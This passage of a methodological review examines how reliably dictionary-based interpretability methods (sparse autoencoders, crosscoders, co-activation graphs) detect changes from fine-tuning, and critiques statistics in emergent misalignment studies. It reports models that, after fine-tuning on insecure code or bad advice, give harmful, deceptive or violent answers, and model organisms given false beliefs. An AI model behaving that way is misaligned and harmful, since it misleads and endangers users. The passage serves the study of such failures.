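Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated to country names. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

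Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent recurs. The average recurrence rate was about 75 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and compared only decoder directions. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent.

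| Training rule | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |

The L1 penalty, which causes false labels in crosscoders, gave the most reproducible dictionaries in this experiment, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The experiment did not test crosscoders, but if they behave the same way, replacing L1 with BatchTopK reduces false labels and makes the dictionaries less reproducible. With TopK, longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

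A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have stabilised. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

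### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

An unstable latent may still be meaningful. Two people can correctly describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of one dictionary rarely matched those of another, but each dictionary's unstable latents together spanned much the same subspace, or set of directions.

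Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features with separate directions and 20 features confined to one plane. Retrained dictionaries recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries still recovered much of the plane. They note that this shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The subspace in GPT-2 was also far larger than a plane. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents covered 59 to 65 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, so knowing the subspace only slightly narrows down where any one feature lies.

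A claim such as "fine-tuning created a feature for harmful requests" therefore needs evidence that the latent recurs when the dictionary is retrained. If the latent is missing from one dictionary of the base model, that model may still represent harmful requests through a different set of latents. A few retrained dictionaries give only a rough estimate of the recurrence rate, since even a latent that appears in all five out of five has a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 100 per cent. If the latent doesn't recur, a researcher can claim at most that activations changed somewhere within a group of directions.

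A latent with a convincing description may still fail to recur, so recurrence has to be checked separately. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

The cutoff in TopK dictionaries can also exaggerate a small change. A TopK dictionary scores every latent and sets all but the k highest scores to zero, so a latent just below the cutoff looks inactive. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed one latent at a time from a model's activations and recorded which latents the dictionary at the next layer selected. In five public pairs of dictionaries, the selection changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When a latent entered or left the selection, its reported strength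 typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its underlying score. A slight effect of fine-tuning could likewise make a latent appear to switch on, so comparing scores before the cutoff is applied is safer.

### A null test on identical copies

A method designed to find small differences may be especially likely to produce false ones. Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses BatchTopK and adds a term to the training objective for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 20 per cent of its latents for shared concepts, and only the other 80 per cent contribute to that term.

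Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have a known trait, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model and judged them by the texts that activated them and by their effect on the model's answers. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten cases, compared with four for a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active latents. A method that finds no relevant latent has missed a real difference, although Kassem and colleagues describe the other methods' failures as false positives. Some of the ten successes were weaker than others. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences, but adding the latent they found to its base model made the base model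 talk more about animals in general.

Kassem and colleagues tested whether the method creates false differences by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent, they calculated one copy's share of the combined length of the two directions, which is 0.5 if the lengths are equal. The share was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent, and none of these latents had a systematic effect on behaviour. This is good evidence that the method doesn't create large differences where none exist.

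It is also an easy test. Identical copies have the same activations on any given text, so the difference that the extra term has to reconstruct is zero. In the four-part sum, the effect of the intervention, the effect of fine-tuning in general and run-to-run noise are all zero, which leaves only instrument noise. The result does not show how many latents would look specific to one model if the two models differed only by chance.

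Comparing two reruns of the same recipe is a harder null test than comparing identical copies. Both reruns include the intervention, so a latent that represents it should appear as shared. A latent that appears specific to one rerun reflects either chance in training or a crosscoder error. The two models may really differ in this respect, but the intervention can't explain the difference. Reruns can end up far apart, as Chen and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning runs did, so this test could produce many more apparent differences than one with identical copies.

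The margin for error may be small. In a version of the experiment without access to the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent for a real fine-tune reached 52.5 per cent of the combined length, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their main results. That is only about three times as far from an even split as the most extreme latent in the identical copies. Two reruns could plausibly differ by as much, so attributing a latent to the intervention would also require a control run.

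### Other checks and their blind spots

| Check | Problem it can expose | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, trained on the base model and applied to both | Differences between separately trained dictionaries | Concepts for which that dictionary has no latent |
| Retrained dictionaries | Latents that depend on the seed | Errors that every retraining repeats |
| A random dictionary | High scores that require no learned features | A learned latent that misdescribes the model |
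| Steering or ablation | Latents that have no effect on behaviour | A latent that already worked in the base model |

A fixed dictionary removes the need to match latents between dictionaries, but its latents are learned from the base model. Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the latents that appeared specific to the chat model. They suggest that the two models may have been too different or the dictionary too small, among other explanations. OpenAI had successfully used the same approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

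Retraining a crosscoder cannot correct a bias that recurs across training runs. Minder and colleagues examined an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained independently on the same pair of models, and many of its 265 chat-only latents showed the same errors. A researcher who relied on agreement between L1 crosscoders could have mistaken these errors for real differences between the models.

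A random dictionary shows how high a score can be without any learning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Beating the random dictionary is necessary but not sufficient, because a dictionary affected by complete shrinkage could also beat it.

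Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations as the model writes, and ablation removes it. A related test by Minder and colleagues showed the weakness of the L1 labels. They ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents by Δ, split them in half, and added each half to the base model's activations. With BatchTopK, the higher half closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions over the first few words of an answer, and the lower half closed only 6 per cent. With L1, the lower half did better.

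A latent can affect behaviour without being new to the fine-tuned model. Kassem and colleagues found a latent that increased harmful answers in models fine-tuned on bad advice. Adding it to the base model also produced harmful answers, which that model did not otherwise give. The base model could evidently already respond to this direction, and fine-tuning may only have made it active more often. Ablation can instead understate a latent's effect, because removing the latent may change little if others carry the same information.

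A feature that has rotated is especially easy to mistake for a new one. Suppose that fine-tuning turns a feature's direction by 60 degrees without changing its strength or the texts that activate it. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.5, below the usual cutoff of 0.7, so comparing two separate dictionaries would make it look as if one feature had disappeared and another had appeared. A fixed dictionary would show the old feature at half strength, and the rest would appear in other latents or in the reconstruction error. A crosscoder can represent the rotation correctly, as one latent with a different direction in each model, but an L1 crosscoder can also split the feature into two latents without increasing the L1 penalty.

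Latent Scaling doesn't fully solve this problem, because it uses the chat model's direction for both models. If the base model represents the feature equally strongly at an angle θ to that direction, and no other latent interferes, then ν = cos θ. A rotation of more than about 78 degrees brings ν below 0.2, which makes the feature look specific to the chat model. Comparing the texts that activate the old and new latents can reveal this error, but the comparison is inconclusive if the feature has also started to respond to different texts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders provide no way to distinguish a new latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

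## Scoring an internal change against repeated runs

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions, and repeated each recipe with new seeds to measure how far apart its reruns ended up. They then compared the fine-tuned models' distance from the base model with the distances between reruns.

### A graph of latents that are active together

Chen and colleagues ran the model on 500 short passages of general text and recorded its activations at the last token of each passage in layers 14 and 22. A sparse autoencoder for each layer turned the activations into at most 50 active latents. Both autoencoders came from the base model, and the researchers applied the same two to every fine-tuned model.

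Any latent i in layer 14 can form an edge with any latent j in layer 22. The weight of the edge is

w_ij = average over the 500 passages of (strength of i × strength of j)

An edge is heavy if both latents are often strong on the same passage. Two sets of 50 active latents give at most 2,500 non-zero products per passage, and the researchers counted the 2,000 largest. The 10,000 heaviest edges make up the model's co-activation graph. The edges are correlations, so a heavy edge doesn't mean the first latent activates the second.

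The distance between two graphs depends on how many edges they share:

J = (edges in both graphs) / (edges in at least one graph)

D = 1 − J

J is the edge-Jaccard similarity, and D = 1 − J is the displacement. Replacing x of the 10,000 edges with new ones gives J = (10,000 − x)/(10,000 + x), so replacing 300 edges gives a displacement of about 0.058.

### The rerun band

The SFT recipe trained a LoRA adapter for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calls. Four runs with different seeds form six pairs (k runs form k(k − 1)/2). The displacements for the six pairs ranged from 0.034 to 0.038 (the rerun band), so two reruns differed in about 175 to 194 of their 10,000 edges. These four runs and one earlier run of the same recipe were at distances of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, or roughly 294 to 317 edges.

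A distance from the base is outside the band only if it is greater than every distance between reruns. All five SFT runs passed this test, and the smallest distance from the base was 1.5 times the largest distance between reruns. But a researcher with only one run would have seen about 300 changed edges and might have started to interpret them one by one, although a second run would have differed from the first on about 185 edges.

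Chen and colleagues also express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a base-to-run similarity and the average similarity of the reruns. The earlier run had a z-score of −17.8, which would be practically impossible by chance under a normal distribution. However, they use the score only to describe the size of the difference, because the standard deviation comes from six overlapping distances.

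A z-score can also be large simply because the standard deviation among reruns is very small. An earlier draft reported z = −30.7 for a second similarity measure, the weighted edge cosine. Across 15 pairs of reruns, every stored value of that measure was 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991. The standard deviation was 0.000046, less than half a unit in the last recorded digit. The score was a product of rounding, so Chen and colleagues withdrew it. They now calculate z only if the spread among reruns exceeds the precision of the recorded values.

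### The rank floor

The number of runs limits how much statistical confidence the band can provide, however far the base is from its reruns. Suppose fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does. Then the base is one more member of the group, and the k + 1 models are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves every probability the same.

A model is the odd one out if it is farther from each of the others than any of the others are from one another. At most one of the k + 1 models can be the odd one out. If models A and B both were, then for any third model C, A would be farther from C than B is, and B would be farther from C than A is, which is impossible. Each model has the same chance of being the odd one out, so the probability that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

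This limit, which Chen and colleagues call the rank floor, doesn't depend on the size of the displacement. It would be the same for a base ten times as far away. If a researcher looks at only one base-to-run distance instead of all k, the limit is even weaker, at 1/k.

| Result | Smallest p-value it can support |
|---|---|
| Base outside the band for all of 4 reruns | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Base outside the band for all of 19 reruns | 1/20 = 0.05 |
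| Base outside the band for all of 20 reruns | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| Two recipes, 4 runs each, with ranges that do not overlap | 1/35 ≈ 0.029 |

Counting pairs of reruns does not get around the floor on the p-value, because the pairs are not independent. Four reruns give six distances, but each run appears in three of them, so one unusual run raises half of the distances at once. A base-to-run distance greater than all six therefore does not justify a p-value of 1/7, and one greater than all 190 distances from 20 reruns does not justify 1/191. Treating the pairs as independent, like the leaf bags in Hurlbert's work on ecology, is pseudoreplication.

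The limit is strict because exchangeability allows groups in which one model, chosen at random, is always far from the rest. Such groups are plausible, since two of the three Greek fine-tunes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared had nearly the same score and the third failed. Measuring how often this happens requires more runs.

The last row of the table concerns a different question, whether two recipes displace the graph by different amounts. If they don't, all 70 ways of dividing eight runs into two labelled groups of four are equally likely. In only two of these divisions does every run in one group show a larger displacement than every run in the other, and 2/70 is 1/35. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general rule for tests that compare a result with m other equally likely arrangements:

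p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

where b is the number of those arrangements that look at least as extreme as the real one. The added 1 is the real arrangement, which is also one of the possibilities. They wrote for geneticists, who often left it out. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 random arrangements for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no later correction for the number of tests could remove them. Researchers who search a dictionary of thousands of latents for differences face the same danger.

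The smallest p-value a permutation test can give depends on how many distinct ways the samples can be divided between the groups. PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software for ecology, points out that with three samples in each of two groups there are only ten distinct arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 10 per cent. It also warns that when three groups are compared in pairs, four samples per group are too few for any comparison to reach the threshold of 0.05/3 that a standard correction requires. A study that used this test and correction to compare SFT, DPO and GRPO, with four runs of each, therefore couldn't find a significant difference between any pair, however large the difference was.

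The argument for the band relies on a weak assumption, that the base could have been one more run. Every run actually starts from the base. If the runs scattered around it in random directions, the base would be closer to the runs than most of them are to one another, like the centre of a circle compared with points on the rim. Chance alone would then rarely put the base outside the band, and the true p-value might be well below the floor. Chen and colleagues don't claim this extra margin, because they can't show that their graphs behave this way.

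### Supervised fine-tuning

With four reruns and a floor of 1/5, the evidence for a real SFT effect has to come mostly from its size and from replication. After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues followed a preregistered plan to bring the total to 20 seeded reruns. They also repeated the test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of dictionaries, and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

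| SFT experiment | Runs | Between reruns (D) | From the base (D) | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | 20 | 0.030–0.039 | 0.057–0.064 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 4 | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, full fine-tuning | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |

The extra 16 runs widened the band only slightly at the top, and none of them came close to the base distances. Reruns of the full fine-tune were up to 0.126 apart, twice the largest distance between a LoRA run and the base, so a band from one recipe is a poor guide to the noise in another.

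The result doesn't depend on the particular graph either. Chen and colleagues tried four other measures on the 20 LoRA runs and the four full fine-tunes, including two that compare raw activations in layer 22 without a dictionary. Every run stayed outside its band on every measure.

They also replaced the trained dictionaries with random ones of the same size and sparsity. The average distance between graphs from different runs rose from 0.037 to 0.120, but the SFT displacement also rose, from 0.063 to 0.160, and the z-score barely changed, from −15.9 to −16.4. The test used only one random draw and compared the SFT displacement with the spread among reinforcement-learning runs, not among repeated SFT runs. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the learned latents created the difference, and it means that detecting the difference does not support any interpretation of those latents.

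The band accounts for run-to-run noise, but it can't show how much of the displacement comes from the function-calling examples and how much from fine-tuning of any kind, because no control run trained on other text for the same 29 steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their set of 900 examples is narrow and that the displacement may be a trace of that narrowness, like the traces in activation differences that largely disappeared when researchers mixed in ordinary text.

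### DPO and a pattern that came from the hardware

The comparison with DPO is closer to a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues trained four DPO runs with the same type of adapter as the four seeded SFT runs and for the same 29 steps. The DPO runs ended between 0.032 and 0.036 from the base and the SFT runs between 0.057 and 0.061, so the ranges don't overlap and the p-value is 1/35. The gap between the ranges is more than five times as wide as either range. This comparison doesn't require a rerun band or treating the base as another run.

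This comparison is still between two whole training recipes, DPO and SFT. The DPO runs trained on 398 pairs of answers instead of SFT's 900 examples, used no dropout, and had a learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) one tenth as large. The smaller learning rate alone could explain much of the gap. The 1/35 figure also comes from a test the researchers had not planned before seeing the data.

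The first version of the DPO data had a worse confound. All 900 rejected answers were long passages of written-out reasoning, while the preferred answers were short function calls. Training on these pairs would have taught the model which format to use rather than which call was correct. Chen and colleagues noticed this before training any of the seeds and rebuilt the pairs from answers that were at least function calls.

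It is much less clear whether DPO moved the graph beyond its own band. The researchers measured it after 12, 29 and 60 steps, with a separate set of four runs for the 12-step test. In the submitted version of the paper, the number of runs outside the band rose from none to two to all four, which looked like a dose effect. They later found that graphs they had built on different types of graphics processor (GPU) weren't comparable. The pattern disappeared when they rebuilt all the graphs on one type.

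| DPO steps | Average displacement from the base, one GPU type | Outside the band, mixed GPU types | Outside the band, one GPU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0327 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 29 | 0.0329 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | 0.0342 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Chen and colleagues withdrew their claim of a dose effect. Five times as much training increased the average displacement (second column) by less than 5 per cent. At each dose, some runs lay just inside the upper edge of the band and others just outside, so tiny shifts could change how many fell outside it.

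The stored graph of the base model differed by 0.037 from a new graph of the same model, made with the same code and text. The researchers traced the difference to the type of GPU. When they rebuilt four old graphs on the type they had first used, the new graphs matched the originals bit for bit. On a newer type, the H200, the same four graphs differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.037, about as much as one training run differs from another. Different GPUs probably round and add numbers in slightly different ways, which is enough to reorder the edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff.

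Rounding can also affect what models write. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Scores on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent, even though the models always chose their most probable next token.

Repeated readings of an unchanged model, the usual check for instrument noise, would have missed the problem because two graphs built on the same type of GPU are identical. The error appeared only in comparisons across GPU types, and in the submitted version most of the run graphs were built on a different type from the base graph. The cutoff then magnified the error. Li found a similar weakness in attribution graphs, which trace how latents in one layer influence those in the next. By combining latents from a dictionary with one seed, Li could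 reconstruct 85 per cent of the squared size of a graph from a dictionary with another seed. The figure fell to 47 per cent when the second dictionary's graph kept only its own selected latents.

The SFT result held after the rebuild because its original margin was large. The z-score went from −20.0 to −17.8, and all five runs stayed outside the band. On Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance from the base was 1.69 times the top of the band before the rebuild and 1.72 times afterwards.

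Unlike the SFT runs, the DPO runs all saw the data in the same order, which may have made the DPO band too narrow. Chen and colleagues trained four more runs of 29 steps with shuffled data, and none was outside its band. Even with the order fixed, the runs were not repeatable. In a separate check, two runs with the same seed, data and hardware matched for five steps and then diverged.

### Reinforcement learning within its band

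Chen and colleagues had five full GRPO fine-tunes of 100 to 300 steps to compare. The runs were 0.035 to 0.039 from each other and 0.034 to 0.039 from the base, and all of them were within the band. In one run that they measured at several points, the displacement didn't grow between step 100 and step 300.

GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53 per cent in the base model to about 89 per cent, a gain of 36 points (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 50). SFT changed the graph much more but raised accuracy by 11 points (interval −3 to 24). An earlier draft interpreted this to mean that reinforcement learning changes what the model does while leaving its structure almost intact.

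Chen and colleagues withdrew that claim too, because they had measured accuracy on function calls but displacement on general text. When they built the graphs from function-calling prompts instead, the spread among the GRPO runs was about 25 times as large, and even SFT fell well inside it, with a z-score of −1.06. Since the test can't detect the SFT change on these prompts, it can't rule out a GRPO change either.

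Some of the distance between the five GRPO runs also reflects differences in the training recipe, because one run had an extra term in the reward and the runs stopped at different steps. This widens the GRPO band and makes it easier for the base to fall inside.

Even a pure band can hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose the runs scatter independently around an average graph, and count the edges in which two graphs differ. Such counts behave like squared distances, so independent parts add up:

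average difference between two runs = 2v

average difference between the base and a run = v + s

where v comes from the scatter of one run and s from the gap between the base and the average of the runs. The two averages are equal when s = v. If the base graph contained no accidental edges of its own, a GRPO run in the middle of the band would therefore point to a shared change as large as the scatter, and the band rule would still report nothing.

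The GPU rebuilds suggest a less dramatic reading. If rounding alone can displace a graph by 0.03 or more, many of the base graph's borderline edges are probably as accidental as those of any run. The base would then have its own scatter of about v, which would account for most or all of s and leave little to attribute to a shared change. The base would resemble one more run, as the rank floor assumes, but much of the band would measure how easily the graph reacts to small disturbances rather than differences in what the runs learned. Neither reading gives a reliable estimate of how much light reinforcement learning changed the model, and Chen and colleagues report only that they failed to detect a change.

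### A signature already present in the base

Some researchers look for the effects of training in the fine-tuned model alone. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1 per cent of active latents in layer 22 received 42.9 per cent of the total edge weight. The base model's graph was also concentrated. When Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned its weights among its edges, the top latents' share was only about 33 per cent, some 20 standard deviations below the base graph's actual share. A study without the base model could easily have attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

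The base model, which had received no reinforcement learning, had a share of 42.7 per cent, and 31 of its 32 most heavily connected latents were the same as in the GRPO model. SFT lowered the share slightly, to 41.6 per cent. The random reassignment test ruled out chance, but the base model's original training had produced the concentration.

Heavier training can change the share. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it was about 6 percentage points higher than the base model's 34.7 per cent, though part of the rise may be due to testing a chat model on text without its usual formatting.

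Two other apparent findings were measurement artifacts. The average number of active latents is a common measure of whether training makes a model's representations sparser, but it could not show a change on the Qwen models because the dictionary always selects exactly 50. Concentration also did not rise with model size when measured in the same way, at 42.7 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and 35.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The supposed scaling law, a rise from 51 per cent in a small model to 84 per cent in a model with 8 billion parameters, compared different model families, and the 84 per cent figure used 1 per cent of the whole dictionary instead of 1 per cent of the active latents.

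### A change in structure and a change in mechanism

Chen and colleagues found 138 displaced edges, which the base and six GRPO runs all kept but the earlier SFT run dropped. Of these, 86 led to a single latent in layer 22, which responds to numbers, blank space and markup and is active on 62 per cent of tokens. At the source end, the latents that lost the most weight were also common ones, which respond to boilerplate and function words. One possible explanation is that SFT made the model respond less to boilerplate.

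They tested this by removing those source latents from the activations and measuring the target latent in layer 22. If SFT had cut a connection, the removal should have had less effect in the fine-tuned model. Instead, it made the target latent 4.9 per cent more active in the base model and 5.7 per cent more active in the fine-tuned model. The sources had been suppressing the target, which a co-activation graph can't show, and the suppression was no weaker after SFT.

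A graph can change without any change in what the model computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits extracted from different samples of inputs. A circuit is a set of internal connections that appears to carry out a task. Circuits for the same task had an edge-Jaccard similarity of only 0.37 to 0.79. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that circuits with different structures can perform the same computation.

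They therefore registered a broader test before running it. They collected the source latents that were specific to the SFT graph and those specific to the base graph. On 4,816 new passages, they replaced the contribution of each set with its contribution from another passage and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Both models received both treatments, and the quantity of interest has the same form as a BACI contrast:

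(effect of SFT latents − effect of base latents) in the SFT model − (effect of SFT latents − effect of base latents) in the base model

A positive result would mean that the SFT-specific latents were more important in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. A new mechanism built from these latents should produce that result.

The SFT-specific latents clearly affected the SFT model's predictions. With graphs of 10,000 edges, replacing them changed the predictions 12 times as much on average as replacing a comparable random set. The ratio of the medians was only 3.5, so a minority of passages with very large effects must have raised the average. But the contrast was negative, at −0.016 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.022 to −0.011) with 10,000 edges and −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) with 5,000. Both values are small, about 5 per cent of the effect of replacing the SFT-specific latents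 in the SFT model, but their sign is the opposite of what a new mechanism would produce.

At 2,000 edges, the base-specific latents had less effect on the base model than random ones did, so the test failed a check the researchers had set in advance. A second SFT run failed the same check at 2,000 and 5,000 edges and gave another negative contrast at 10,000. The overall verdict under the registered rules was mixed, and Chen and colleagues stopped describing the SFT result as "rewiring" and now claim only that SFT displaces the graph.

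## Control runs and repeated seeds in studies of emergent misalignment

A change in behaviour is easier to interpret than a displaced graph, but it combines the same four parts. Emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task, is a useful example because several groups have studied it with different controls and numbers of runs.

### Insecure code and its two controls

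Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

Experiments on emergent misalignment used two main controls. The first fine-tuned the model on secure code, to test whether training on coding requests is enough to cause the misalignment. However, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the secure and insecure datasets share fewer than 5 per cent of their prompts, so a difference between the two runs could partly reflect different requests. The second control kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for teaching purposes. This largely removed the broad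 misalignment, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and the context in which the assistant supplies the code must matter.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 preregistered ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight after seeing the answers. Choosing questions this way can also widen the gap between treated and control runs, because it favours questions on which the treated model happened to do badly.

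The educational control gave a different result in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure and educational datasets and collected 400 answers per arm. The original model gave no misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers in the insecure arms and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent in the educational arms. If the original model had been the only comparison, the insecure arms would have looked like a weak case of emergent misalignment.

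As expected, Nadaf did find that the first training step pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more on insecure code than on the educational version. The difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both datasets shared. A step on ordinary chat data pushed the model further towards harmful answers than a step on insecure code did, so most of this early signal has little to do with insecurity.

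### Two seeds for each of twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and scored the base model too. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Test | Base | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own alignment benchmark | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

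On the first two tests, training on secure code changed the score by less than 2 points, so nearly all of the insecure model's drop came from the insecure data. On TruthfulQA, the insecure model scored 19.5 points below the secure-code control but only 12 below the base model, because training on secure code raised the score by 7.5 points. On the eight original questions, 7.5 per cent of the insecure model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent of the secure model's. This effect was in the same direction as the original result but well under half the size.

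Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure run's average score minus the insecure run's, so a positive number means insecure code did more harm to alignment. They used two seeds and called the effect consistent if it was significant on both, and inconsistent, or partial, if it was significant on only one.

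| Model | First seed | Second seed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Partial |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Partial |
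| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | No result | None |

Five other models showed no significant difference on either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's summary table lists seven unaffected models, but their text mentions only six because it leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which has only one seed.

None of the three models labeled "partial" shows a clear difference between seeds, although the label suggests that the effect depends on the seed. One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two seeds differ. As a rough check, the published p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The gap of 0.95 between its seeds then has a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²) = 1.38 and a p-value of about 0.5. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the p-values for the gap would be about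 0.14 and 0.07 if both seeds had similar standard errors.

The two seeds of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave results with opposite signs, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the gap between them. On the second seed, the insecure run was significantly better aligned than the secure run. The rule therefore labels the effect "partial" in three models whose seeds may well agree, and "none" in the model whose seeds most clearly disagree. The labels also don't reflect the size of the effect. Averaged over both seeds, the effect is larger in Llama-3.1-70B (1.53) and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (1.82) than in Qwen3-235B (1.12), which is labeled "consistent".

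The p-values come from tests on completions, so they show whether two particular models differ. Using them to predict the results of further runs would be pseudoreplication. The study collected more than a million responses, but its comparison of open models uses 23 pairs of runs. If each pair counts as one observation, the 95 per cent interval is −0.1 to 2.3 for Qwen3-235B and −4.9 to 12.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

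Those intervals are so wide because each is calculated from only two numbers. The largest gap between two seeds of any model was 1.36. The smaller of DeepSeek-V3.1's two effects was more than twice that, so its effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-235B's two effects were close to each other but smaller than 1.36, so the evidence for them is weaker.

The control runs also overturned one of the study's findings. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), which Schreiber and Goldstein first described as "the harder they fall". But initial alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure and secure runs (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They concluded that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Part of the original correlation may also be an artefact, since an error in a model's base score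 affects both its measured initial alignment and its measured loss of alignment.

Their title comes from a further claim, that misalignment appears only after a model has almost finished learning the task. They defined the safe checkpoint as the last one at which the secure and insecure runs did not differ significantly. On average, the model had learned 93 per cent of the task by then. But a non-significant difference can still be large. By this standard, the finished Llama-3.1-70B run with an effect of 0.99 counts as safe, although the Qwen3-235B run with an effect of 1.02 does not. The safe checkpoint also varied with the seed. Qwen3-235B had learned 97 per cent of the task by that point on one seed and 75 per cent on the other.

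Early stopping worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint late enough to keep 90 per cent of the training progress. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The timing of misalignment may therefore depend on the dataset.

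### Matched answers for thirteen datasets

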